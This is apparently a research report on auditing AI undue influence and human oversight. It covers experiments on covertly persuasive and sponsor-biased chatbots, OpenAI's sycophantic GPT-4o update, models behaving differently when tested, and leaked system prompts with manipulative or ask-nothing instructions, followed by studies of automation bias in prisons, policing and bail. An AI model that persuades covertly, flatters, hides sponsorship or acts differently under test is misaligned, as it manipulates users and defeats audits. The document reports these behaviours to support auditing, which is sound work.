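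However, the experiments don't show that opinions and actions are unrelated in general. They compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment and eight strategies in the second. All eight strategies raised signing by between 16 and 24 points, so there was little variation in signing for changes in opinion to predict. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and most of the people who signed may have needed only a reminder.

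In the experiments with expert persuaders, some participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and a model increased them by 21.3 pence. But when the researchers offered these participants another chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the model had a detectable effect on donations.

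### Sponsored advice

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,012 people who regularly read ebooks were asked to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles. The software picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored" and promoted them in one of five ways. If the promotion had no effect, about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book.

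The table also gives a detection score, which is the share of the books participants named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Method of promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first, described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
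| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. The large effect came from one instruction in the system prompt.

The labels reduced the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, but chance could explain the difference. This is weak evidence that labels don't work, because the published margins of error are compatible with anything from no reduction to one of about 12 points. The people who saw labels also took part a few weeks after those who didn't. Even a 12-point reduction, though, would leave most of the effect in place.

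The chatbot rarely invented facts, so an auditor who checked its facts would have found little wrong. On average, it wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It also described unsponsored books flatly or added caveats to them. This treatment of the unsponsored books predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored book did. The software had picked the sponsored books at random, so sponsorship must have caused the differences in how the chatbot described the books. Auditors can run the same test on a real shopping assistant if its owner lets them reassign the sponsors.

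Participants could afterwards swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people. But the sponsored books were on average as good as the others, so people had little reason to regret choosing them. A real sponsor may be paying because its product wouldn't sell on its merits. When the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, apparently because a few people rejected the influence on reflection.

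### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

A chatbot can also have an undue influence without a sponsor or covert goal. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week at the time. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version tried to please users by flattering them, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

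The update had passed OpenAI's checks before release. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed the problem on having given too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI used signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. These ratings show whether someone liked a reply, and people often like replies that agree with them. Such ratings are also poor evidence in an audit, because a flattering model can get better ratings than an honest one.

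A better test would measure how often a system endorses bad plans, which ratings miss. An auditor could write 200 messages in which a user proposes a bad plan, such as putting all their savings into a friend's restaurant, and send each one several times to the old and new versions of the system. If the old version endorsed 10% of the plans and the new one endorsed 40%, the auditor would have found the problem before anyone lost money. The test would also need long conversations, since a model may object to a plan at first but endorse it when the user insists.

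OpenAI promised to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery, and to add safeguards for honesty. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025), the company also concluded that it should test for behaviour and personality problems as it would for any safety risk. This change is sensible because a company may otherwise treat an irritating personality as a matter of taste, not as a reason to delay a release. Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first explanation thin, welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage. He noted that this version of GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch.

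### Benchmarks, system prompts and trials

The main ways to audit a chatbot for undue influence are to test its replies, read its hidden instructions and observe its effect on people.

A benchmark is a standard set of test messages or simulated conversations with a method for scoring the replies. DarkBench, for example, tests for tactics such as flattery and attempts to keep users from leaving. Benchmarks cost little to run and auditors can repeat them after every update, but no real person takes part, so they can't show whether a tactic works on people. Simulated users can also distort the results. When Akbulut and colleagues had another language model play the participant, the model told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies, about twice the rate in conversations with people. When the model was given only a covert goal, the rate was 22.3% with simulated participants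 and 8.8% with people. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Reading the system prompt can be quicker. Only 14.6% of the shoppers noticed any bias when the chatbot had instructions to persuade them and hide that it was doing so, but anyone who read those instructions would have seen the problem at once. But companies rarely publish their system prompts, so for *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used collections of leaked or published prompts from 88 commercial products. A language model picked out the relevant instructions, trained annotators checked them, and an instruction counted as problematic only if three experts agreed.

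Lin and colleagues found 74 problematic entries and 2,346 protective ones, such as instructions not to lie. At least one problematic instruction appeared in 34 of the 88 products, or 38.6%. One told the chatbot to "cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking". The 38.6% covers more than manipulation, because the category also includes risks such as poor privacy, and some of the instructions told coding assistants to carry out their plans without asking the user first. The researchers set aside another 29 passages as borderline, including one that told a chatbot never to suggest ending the conversation.

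Leaked prompts may be incomplete or out of date, and the products whose prompts leak may not be typical. A prompt also can't show what a model learned in training. In the DeepMind study, when the prompt told the model not to deceive anyone, about one reply in 11 still contained manipulative cues. An auditor who read that prompt would have seen the covert goal but could not have predicted that rate or how many people would change their minds.

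Of these methods, only trials with people measure influence directly. They are slow and expensive, and ethics rules prevent researchers from exposing participants to serious harm. They also depend on people who agree to talk to a chatbot for money and may be more attentive than they would be at home. The table shows what each method can detect.

| Influence | Benchmark | System prompt | Trial with people |
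|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to fear or guilt | Yes, if the test conversations provoke them | Only if the company asked for them | Shows whether people change their minds, but not easily which appeal did it |
| Hidden sponsorship | Yes, if the auditor can change the sponsor and compare replies | Yes, if the instruction is in the prompt | Yes, if people choose sponsored products more often than chance |
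| Flattery learned in training | Yes, if the test includes bad plans | No | Yes, if it measures decisions and not only satisfaction |
| A flood of true or false claims | Counts the claims and checks them | Only if the company asked for it | Shows how far the claims change opinions |
| Growing dependence on the chatbot | No | May reveal instructions that encourage it | Only if the trial lasts long enough |

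An auditor with a limited budget could start by examining the system prompt, run benchmarks on every new version, and save trials for the most important decisions.

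## Experiments that test controls

A control can fail or cause errors of its own, so it needs testing as much as the system it limits. An experimenter can test a control in the same way as advice, by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. The results for right and wrong advice have to be separate, because a control that made welfare officers ignore all their software's recommendations would stop it from misleading them but also deprive them of its help.

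### Judging before seeing the advice

In many public offices, the software gives its assessment first, and an official then confirms or changes it. The official never has to form an independent judgement, so the assessment can anchor the decision. An obvious remedy is to have the official judge first. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this with an imitation of RisCanvi, a program that estimates whether prison inmates in Catalonia will reoffend.

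In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain rated the probability of guilt in three criminal cases as high, medium or low. Each case came with seven witness statements, which either all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A supposed AI rated the probability as high or low, and was right about the first two cases and wrong about the last. Half the participants saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it, then gave their own judgement on a screen that no longer showed the rating. The other half gave their judgement before they saw the rating.

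| Accuracy on the case that the AI got wrong | Saw the rating first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgement, with no rating on the screen | 37% | 66% |
| Decision to confirm or change the rating | 34% | 43% |

People who judged the case before seeing the wrong rating were much more accurate at first (66%) than people who saw the rating first (34%). But once they saw the rating, their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than 34%.

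Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating outright. The published counts imply that another 67 chose "medium", although the witness statements all pointed the same way. Some of these participants may have been unsure anyway, but the fall in accuracy suggests anchoring. An auditor who counted only how often people accepted wrong advice would have missed this.

The second experiment had 260 Spanish speakers, nine cases and clearer witness statements. Participants judged the probability of guilt from 0 (low) to 100 (high). The AI was wrong about three of the cases. When the statements in these three cases pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating gave an average of 18, and people who had already seen the wrong rating gave 28. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71. Again, the order made no significant difference once the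 rating was on the screen. About 31% of those who judged first and 30% of those who saw the rating first made the correct decision in all three cases.

Judging first may also make people less accurate when the AI is right, because they form their opinion without its advice. In the first experiment, 63% of those who saw the AI's ratings first accurately judged both of the cases it had rated correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first. The second experiment found no significant difference of this kind, so any loss of accuracy may be small.

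Neither experiment included people who judged the same case twice without any AI, so part of the fall from 66% to 43% could come from taking a second look, or from being asked to correct an answer instead of giving one. Agudo and colleagues describe more favourable evidence from an experiment by Green and Chen, in which people predicted whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial. People were most accurate when they made their own prediction, saw the software's and then revised theirs.

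Agudo and colleagues suggest going further by having a person make the decision, the software give a second opinion to catch possible mistakes, and another person or a committee settle any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement, which would need more staff. They also complain that auditors usually concentrate on an algorithm's technical performance and ignore details such as when the advice appears and whether officials have to state their own view. In their second experiment, the timing of a wrong rating shifted people's own judgements by 9 or 10 points, an effect that inspecting the software could not have revealed.

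### Warnings

Warning people that the software can be wrong takes less work than adding a step to every decision. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings with the cell images from their earlier work, in which a supposed AI was always wrong about one kind of image. Participants again worked first with the AI and then without it, so their later errors on that kind of image show how much of its bias they had picked up.

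In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, half of the 198 participants read a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group who read the warning but never had the AI's help. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages of its published subgroups.

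| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: general warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The second experiment gives the best evidence for warnings, since people who read one made about half as many errors, a significant difference. The first is less clear. Students who read "20% wrong" did significantly better than those who read nothing, but only in the second half of the images with AI labels, and they did not differ significantly from those who read "80% correct". Vicente and Matute recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy. This seems harmless, but their experiment is weak evidence that the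 wording matters.

The third experiment was the largest and the least encouraging. With the AI on, people who had read the warning made eight times as many errors as those working alone, and did not do significantly better than people who had read no warning. After the AI was turned off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from those who had never used it, while the unwarned group still did. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over. But the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, 15% against 24%, was not significant either. The warning may have helped, but this experiment alone doesn't establish that.

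The results may be weak partly because knowing how often a system fails doesn't tell people when it is failing. In the first experiment, students who received no information about the AI guessed that it was wrong 22% of the time, when the true figure was 17%, and they still copied many of its errors. A warning about the kind of image to watch for would have given them something to check, although an owner who knew which images caused errors could often fix the software instead.

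A warning can also discourage people from following good advice. Vicente and Matute cite research by Gaba and colleagues in which people who read a warning about bias were less likely to trust a model that was fair. The cell experiments are a poor test of this side effect, because people could do the task almost perfectly without the AI and had little to lose by ignoring it. An owner should test a warning on tasks that people do better with the software's help.

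Training can show people errors instead of describing them. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends including cases in which the system failed, and cites research suggesting that direct experience of failures can reduce automation bias. Here too, the owner has to watch for people rejecting good advice, as they may do after seeing an algorithm fail.

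### Forced reflection and explanations

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested the idea by asking participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish and replace it with something similar that contained less. As Agudo and colleagues describe the results, people who had to answer before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better, and followed the suggestion less, than people who saw it first. The forcing step reduced automation bias but did not remove it.

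Explanations are supposed to help people see why the software gave its answer and judge whether its reasons are sound. Vicente and Matute report that some studies found a benefit, while others found that explanations made people rely more on wrong advice. They also cite a systematic review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled many experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

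The psychiatry experiment by Jacobs and colleagues shows that explanations can do harm. According to the EDPS, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly when a wrong recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation. The EDPS warns that a coherent explanation can make a flawed system look sound, and that explanations of routine decisions may not reveal where a system fails.

The EDPS also cites more hopeful work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that people valued explanations most when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and they had a reason, such as money, to get the answer right. Simplicity seems to have helped in this case but hurt in the other. This may be because some explanations let people check the answer, while others only make it sound plausible. Anyone can check a route that software draws through a maze by tracing the line to see whether it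 crosses a wall. But when software lists the symptoms that favour a drug, the drug may be wrong for the patient even if the list is accurate.

*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, a Parliament Magazine article by researchers, reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how it worked and several rounds of using it.

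### Human oversight by professionals

Most participants so far were students or paid volunteers, but the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested human oversight with professionals in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first asked 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to add up numbers against the clock and to play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train software that predicted who would perform well.

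One version of the software took gender and nationality into account. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out both characteristics, which lowered measured accuracy from over 91% to 84.5%. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, using the fair software, the discriminatory software or no software. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

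The experiment also tested warnings and explanations. The researchers told users of the discriminatory version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how gender and nationality had affected each applicant's grade. These professionals still followed the discriminatory version as readily as others followed the fair one.

Without software, the professionals tended to favour women. This gap disappeared with the fair version of the software and reversed with the discriminatory version, so that they favoured men. The discriminatory version also led them to choose fewer Italians, and the fair version did not reduce nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices to the same degree under all three arrangements.

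These shifts happened even though the professionals relied little on the software. When it gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the main problem as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. But a small influence that always pushes in the same direction can still change who gets a job, so an auditor who saw the 55% might have wrongly concluded that the professionals were safely independent.

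The experiment shows that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, but it does not show that oversight was useless. The researchers compared professionals using software with professionals working alone, whereas a law that requires oversight is meant to improve on software deciding alone. The professionals often ignored the software's advice, so there may have been less discrimination than if the software had decided alone.

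The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. In *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This is a sensible idea, but the experiment did not test it.

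Letting people override software can also make them more willing to use it without improving their decisions. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova describe an experiment on this in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a post on the Oxford Law Blogs. They asked 292 university students to use short profiles to predict how well other people had done on a maths test. Students could get help from a statistical model or another person, and the two gave almost identical estimates.

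When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% chose the model. Letting them adjust the estimate raised this share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident in their predictions, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate on average. An emergency brake should be used most when errors are large, but the students were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors, and tended to change them by less when they did.

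The students had only a short profile, so they had little basis for spotting a bad estimate. A doctor who has examined the patient, or a caseworker who has visited the family, may know things that the software doesn't. An audit of human oversight should therefore record what information the reviewer has that the software lacks. If the reviewer has none, the owner needs some other reason to expect the reviewer to improve the result.

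### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people mostly can't provide the protection that oversight rules expect of them, and that believing otherwise gives everyone a false sense of security. An agency can then justify buying a doubtful system because an official will check its output. When the check fails, the supplier and the policymakers who approved the system face less pressure to answer for the harm. Agudo and colleagues add that people tend to credit the algorithm when a system succeeds and blame the human overseer when it fails.

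The experiments support Green's doubts about how well people oversee algorithms. The argument about false security is harder to test, because it concerns what agencies buy and whom the public holds responsible. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, being able to adjust estimates made students more confident and less accurate, which is a small version of the effect. But students' choices don't show how a government department would behave without an oversight rule, since it might buy the same system and use it without a reviewer.

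According to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023), Green would require an agency to justify in writing its decision to use an algorithm and to show that its proposed form of oversight works, with new experiments if necessary. Laux largely agrees, but points out that showing that oversight works is easier when everyone accepts the measure of success, such as fewer deaths. People disagree about what a fair decision is, so a report claiming that reviewers protect fairness could create an illusion of certainty.

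The EDPS accepts much of the criticism and warns owners not to use human reviewers as an excuse for deploying a defective system. Its reply is to set out what effective oversight requires. It adopts four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues:

- The reviewer has a practical way to intervene and override the system.
- The reviewer has the information needed to evaluate its output.
- The reviewer has real authority to disagree.
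- The reviewer intends to reduce the risks to the people affected.

The last condition can fail even when the other three hold. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian system that compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and often issued debt notices without adequate review. Staff could in theory reject the notices, but managers prioritised the number issued. Training the staff to recognise automation bias would not have changed that incentive.

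The EDPS also recommends measures to keep reviewers alert when errors are rare, such as Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screener whether they caught each one. It uses the auditor's method of planting known errors as a permanent control, and gives reviewers feedback of the kind that the professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre said they lacked. Because the feedback is on artificial threats, the owner still has to check whether screeners get better at finding real ones.

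Laux assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad incentives, and asks how institutions could limit the damage. His six principles are written justification, limited terms for overseers, collective decisions, limits on each institution's powers, accountability in court and transparency. Some of them conflict. Rotating auditors, for example, makes it harder for a company to win their loyalty with repeat business, but gives them less time to understand a complicated system. Laux therefore suggests some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

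The EDPS recommends that a second person check critical decisions, either after the first person has decided or separately at the same time. Laux, however, doubts that two people are enough to gain much from combining their judgements, and warns that groups can amplify their members' errors.

The value of a second reviewer depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each misses 30% of wrong recommendations, both will miss only 9% when their mistakes are unrelated, but 30% when the software misleads them in the same cases. Hiding one reviewer's decision from the other doesn't solve this when both see the same recommendation. Having one of them judge the file without the recommendation would probably work better, and an owner could test this by comparing pairs who both see it with pairs in which only one does.

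### Controls on the system itself

All of these controls rely on people to resist bad advice. An owner can instead change when the software gives advice, what it shows or whether it runs at all. The EDPS recommends several such limits. It supports them mainly with examples of accidents and failures, such as a fatal 2016 crash involving a Tesla on autopilot, and not with controlled comparisons of systems with and without the limits.

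Withholding advice in uncertain cases is the most selective of these controls. The EDPS suggests that a system for assessing welfare claims should pass a case to a person when, for instance, the claimant's income records conflict. This might help in the hypothetical welfare office from earlier, where the software was right on 400 files and wrong on 100, and showing its advice led officers to make 20 fewer correct decisions. Suppose the software withheld its advice on the 100 files where it was least certain, and would have been wrong on 60 of them. If officers responded to the remaining advice as before, they would make only 3 fewer correct decisions than with no advice.

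However, officers who know that the software gives no advice in uncertain cases may trust it more than before when it does give advice. If they gave up a correct judgement in 45% of the cases with wrong advice, instead of 30%, the loss would rise from 3 correct decisions to 9. An owner should therefore test how people treat the remaining advice, as well as whether the withheld advice was poor.

This control also depends on the software identifying the cases it can't handle well, and the EDPS cautions that systems often can't do this reliably. A program may be wrong with high confidence about a whole class of cases, as the supposed AI was in the cell experiments. Withholding uncertain advice would not prevent those errors.

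Another option is to remove the recommendation but keep the information. A judge might see a summary of a defendant's past offences and missed court dates without a risk score. A busy judge could then no longer simply adopt the score, but the system would still have some influence because someone chooses what goes into the summary and what comes first. In the experiment by Gillis and colleagues, changing which average scores people saw altered how they rated men and women. None of the experiments in this section compared a recommendation with the same information alone. A suitable test would randomly assign officials to see the information with a recommendation, the information without one, or the original file.

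Limits on use keep a system away from cases it handles badly. The EDPS describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsuitable treatments for some cancer patients, including people with rare cancers or unusual conditions it had not been adequately trained on. IBM relied on doctors to catch such errors, but many had too little time or understanding of the system to challenge it. A hospital could have restricted the software to common cancers on which it had passed a test. The EDPS wants systems to include safeguards that stop them operating outside their intended function. Amazon's face recognition product showed that it is not enough for users to know the limits.

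Suspending the system is the most drastic control, and Vicente and Matute's third experiment happens to include a small test of it. People who had used the biased AI without a warning misclassified 35% of the relevant images while it was on, 31 percentage points more than people who worked alone. Once it was off, they misclassified 24%, still 18 points more than people who had never used it, so less than half of the extra errors disappeared straight away.

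The task took about 13 minutes on average, so it can't show how long such a bias would last in someone who had used a system for years. Suspending a system also takes away its good advice, and officials may have lost practice at deciding without it. The owner of a biased system should therefore plan how officials will manage without the software before suspending it, and should keep planting test cases and comparing decisions afterwards.

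## Records and field studies of deployed systems

Many of the experiments described so far lasted only minutes, while organisations that use decision-support software every day build up years of records. Auditors of these records often quote the override rate, which is the share of cases in which the person decides against the system's recommendation. A very low override rate could mean either that officials have stopped thinking for themselves or that they think carefully and happen to agree with the software.

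### Prison ratings in Catalonia

RisCanvi, the program that prisons in Catalonia use to predict reoffending, rates each inmate's risk as low, medium or high. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, the professionals who make the final decision can disagree with the rating, but seem to agree with it in the great majority of cases.

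Agudo and colleagues, whose experiments imitated RisCanvi, cite a report that officials disagree with the program in only 3.2% of cases, and research in which only 18% of the inmates it had classified as high risk went on to reoffend. These figures, separately or together, don't support the conclusion that officials accept almost everything from a program that is usually wrong.

The published override rate of 3.2% covers all ratings, while the 18% covers only the high ones. If RisCanvi rated 1,000 inmates, 100 of them as high risk, a 3.2% override rate would mean that officials changed 32 ratings. Depending on how many of those 32 were high ratings, officials could have rejected anywhere from none of the high ratings to almost a third of them.

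The override rate also lacks a baseline. Like the welfare officers in the worked example, prison officials may agree with the software because they use much the same evidence as it does.

A high rating means that an inmate is more likely to reoffend than other inmates, not that the inmate will probably reoffend. If 18% of inmates with a high rating reoffend and 5% of the others do, those with a high rating are more than three times as likely to reoffend, and an official could reasonably treat them differently. The 18% figure may also understate the risk, because inmates whom officials keep in prison over a high rating can't reoffend outside, and the police never hear about many crimes.

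A better way to judge the ratings is by how well they rank people. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal justice, describes a common measure called the AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Studies of six tools for pretrial decisions, including COMPAS, found values from 0.64 to 0.73. Scores of this quality contain useful information but are wrong about many individuals.

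Agudo and colleagues' more serious concern is that officials don't see the 18% figure when they use RisCanvi and probably don't know it. An official who takes "high risk" to mean that an inmate will almost certainly reoffend could give the rating far too much weight.

To find out whether RisCanvi unduly influences officials, an auditor would need to know how they rated inmates before seeing the program's rating, whether they raised or lowered the ratings they changed, and how those inmates later behaved. The auditor would also need the parole decisions, since an official can leave a rating unchanged and still give it little weight in the decision. Such data seem to be missing. Gemma Galdon Clavell, head of the auditing organisation Eticas, told Euronews (2024) that there is "no inside data on how people are managing" the algorithm's suggestions.

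Eticas audited RisCanvi from outside, interviewing inmates and staff and comparing public data on prisoners and reoffending with the program's risk factors. In *Automating (In)Justice*, Eticas reported arbitrary correlations between risk factors, professionals who didn't fully understand how the program worked, and inmates who didn't know how it had classified them. Staff who don't understand a rating can't easily check it, so undue influence is likely under these conditions. Eticas also concluded that the program runs with minimal human intervention, and noted that its results change in less than 5% of cases, a figure with the same weakness as the 3.2%.

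Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who defends RisCanvi, told Euronews that it reduces the justice department's errors when releasing inmates who could reoffend. He also co-wrote a user study with Portela, Castillo and colleagues that tested a machine-learning version of the tool. Every group of participants made better predictions after seeing its output, and professionals generally did better than the others. Following such a tool can therefore be sensible, though a user study can't show how prison staff behave at work.

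A separate audit, Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024), examined the software's results for five risks, including self-harm, violence inside prison and violent reoffending, and proposed improvements to the algorithm and its transparency. Such an audit can improve the ratings, but an auditor would need different data to learn how officials use them.

Of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 5,785 had no valid risk assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025). Either staff had not yet assessed them or their assessment had passed its six-month limit. An override rate leaves out these cases because staff had no current rating to accept or reject.

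### Police risk scores in Spain

Spain's police use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent, and a formula adds up the answers, giving some more weight than others. The result is one of five risk levels, which determines how the police protect her.

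Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* calls it especially worrying that officers keep the program's score in 95% of cases, and concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes the 95% figure to a 2014 study. Officials were still citing it a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which reports findings by the New York Times. Officers may have kept the score at the same rate for ten years, or people may have kept repeating one old measurement. An auditor should ask for the date and source of any override rate before using it.

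The 95% figure may also miss some disagreement. Eticas and AlgorithmWatch both say officers can raise a score but don't mention lowering one. Suppose officers think the score is too low in 5 cases out of 100 and too high in another 10. If they can only raise scores, the records will show 95% agreement, although officers disagreed in 15% of cases. Officers also fill in the form themselves, so one who is worried about a woman could mark a doubtful indicator as present and bring the score into line with their own opinion without an override.

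The Star reports that about 8% of women with a "negligible" score and 14% of those with a "low" one have reported further harm. It also reports that since 2007, partners or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom the police had assessed with VioGén. A judicial review covered 98 of these killings, and in 55 of them the woman's score had been negligible or low.

Despite the 55 deaths, the scores seem to contain some information about risk. Eticas reports that only about one in seven of the women who sought police protection in 2021 received it, and that effective protection requires a score of at least medium. This suggests that around 85% of these women had one of the two lowest scores, compared with 56% of the women in the judicial review. The figures come from different years, but they suggest that women with low scores were less likely to be killed than women with higher scores.

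None of this shows how the scores influenced the police. For each woman who died after a low score, an auditor would want to know whether the officer would have protected her if there had been no score. Some officers may have dismissed their doubts because of the score, and others may have judged the risk to be low themselves. Recording the officer's view before the score appears would help distinguish these cases.

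Over 80% of the women Eticas interviewed reported difficulties at an even earlier stage, when answering the questionnaire. Many victims are in shock when they go to the police and struggle to understand the questions or express themselves clearly. If an officer records a confused answer as "not present", the score will be too low, and an officer who later checks the score against the form will not find the error. Only 35% of the women knew their score, so most had no chance to notice such a mistake.

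### How a screen can discourage disagreement

Screen design may partly explain a low override rate. Agudo and colleagues describe RisCanvi's screen as having just two buttons, one to validate the program's assessment and another to modify it.

Rejecting a recommendation can also take more effort than accepting it. Suppose an immigration office requires a written reason only when an official rejects a recommendation. If each reason takes five minutes, an official who rejects 12 recommendations in a day spends an extra hour writing. Managers can also read and criticise these reasons, a risk that officials avoid by accepting every recommendation. An official with a long queue of cases and mild doubts about a recommendation would probably accept it.

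Such a rule may have a good purpose, because officials can also do harm by overriding software on a whim. But it makes the override rate hard to interpret. Some officials would accept the recommendation because it persuaded them, and others would accept it without being persuaded because they wanted to leave work on time. Both count as influence if the officials would have decided differently without the software, but they need different remedies, because a warning about automation bias wouldn't help officials who already know that the recommendation is wrong.

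Eticas recommends that police officers add a justification to the VioGén score as a second professional opinion. If they had to write one for every score, agreeing with the score would take as much work as disagreeing. However, officers might paste in the same sentence every time.

An auditor can test the effect of the form by randomly assigning each case to a version that requires a reason only for rejecting the recommendation, a version that requires a reason for either accepting or rejecting it, or a version that requires no reason. If officials override 4% of recommendations when only rejections require a reason and 12% when no reason is required, the requirement to justify rejections was suppressing disagreement. The auditor would still have to check how many of the extra overrides were correct.

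### A randomised trial in a bail court

Researchers have measured how a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment, influenced court decisions in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses a person's age and criminal history, but not race or gender, to rate the risks that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent crime. A fixed rule turns these ratings into a recommendation. The judge can require a signature bond, where the person signs a promise to return to court and pays nothing, or cash bail, where the person has to deposit money to be released.

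Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe how they ran the trial. A court employee numbered the cases in order as they arrived, and the judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the number was even. The judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the arrested person's job, family or criminal history. The trial enrolled cases for about 30 months from mid-2017, and the published analyses cover 1,891 people arrested in the first 12 months.

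*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports counts that suggest the score influenced the judge's decisions, although the totals don't show it. The judge required a signature bond in exactly 705 cases in each group, and the groups were almost the same size. The table shows percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
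|---|---|---|
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Seeing a lenient recommendation made the judge somewhat more lenient, and seeing a harsh one made the judge harsher. The two shifts cancelled out overall. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 2 to 10 points.

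The judge would have agreed with about 70% of the recommendations without the score, so the score could only increase agreement on the other 30%. The increase of 5.6 points means that, on balance, the score removed nearly a fifth of those disagreements.

The trial also tested whether the score improved the judge's decisions. This is difficult because nobody can see whether a person given cash bail would have behaved well with a signature bond, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

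Random assignment solves part of it. The two groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave well on a signature bond. Each of these people either receives a signature bond, which goes well, or receives cash bail unnecessarily. If the first share rises, the second must fall by the same amount:

$$\text{change in unnecessary cash bail} = -\,(\text{change in signature bonds that go well})$$

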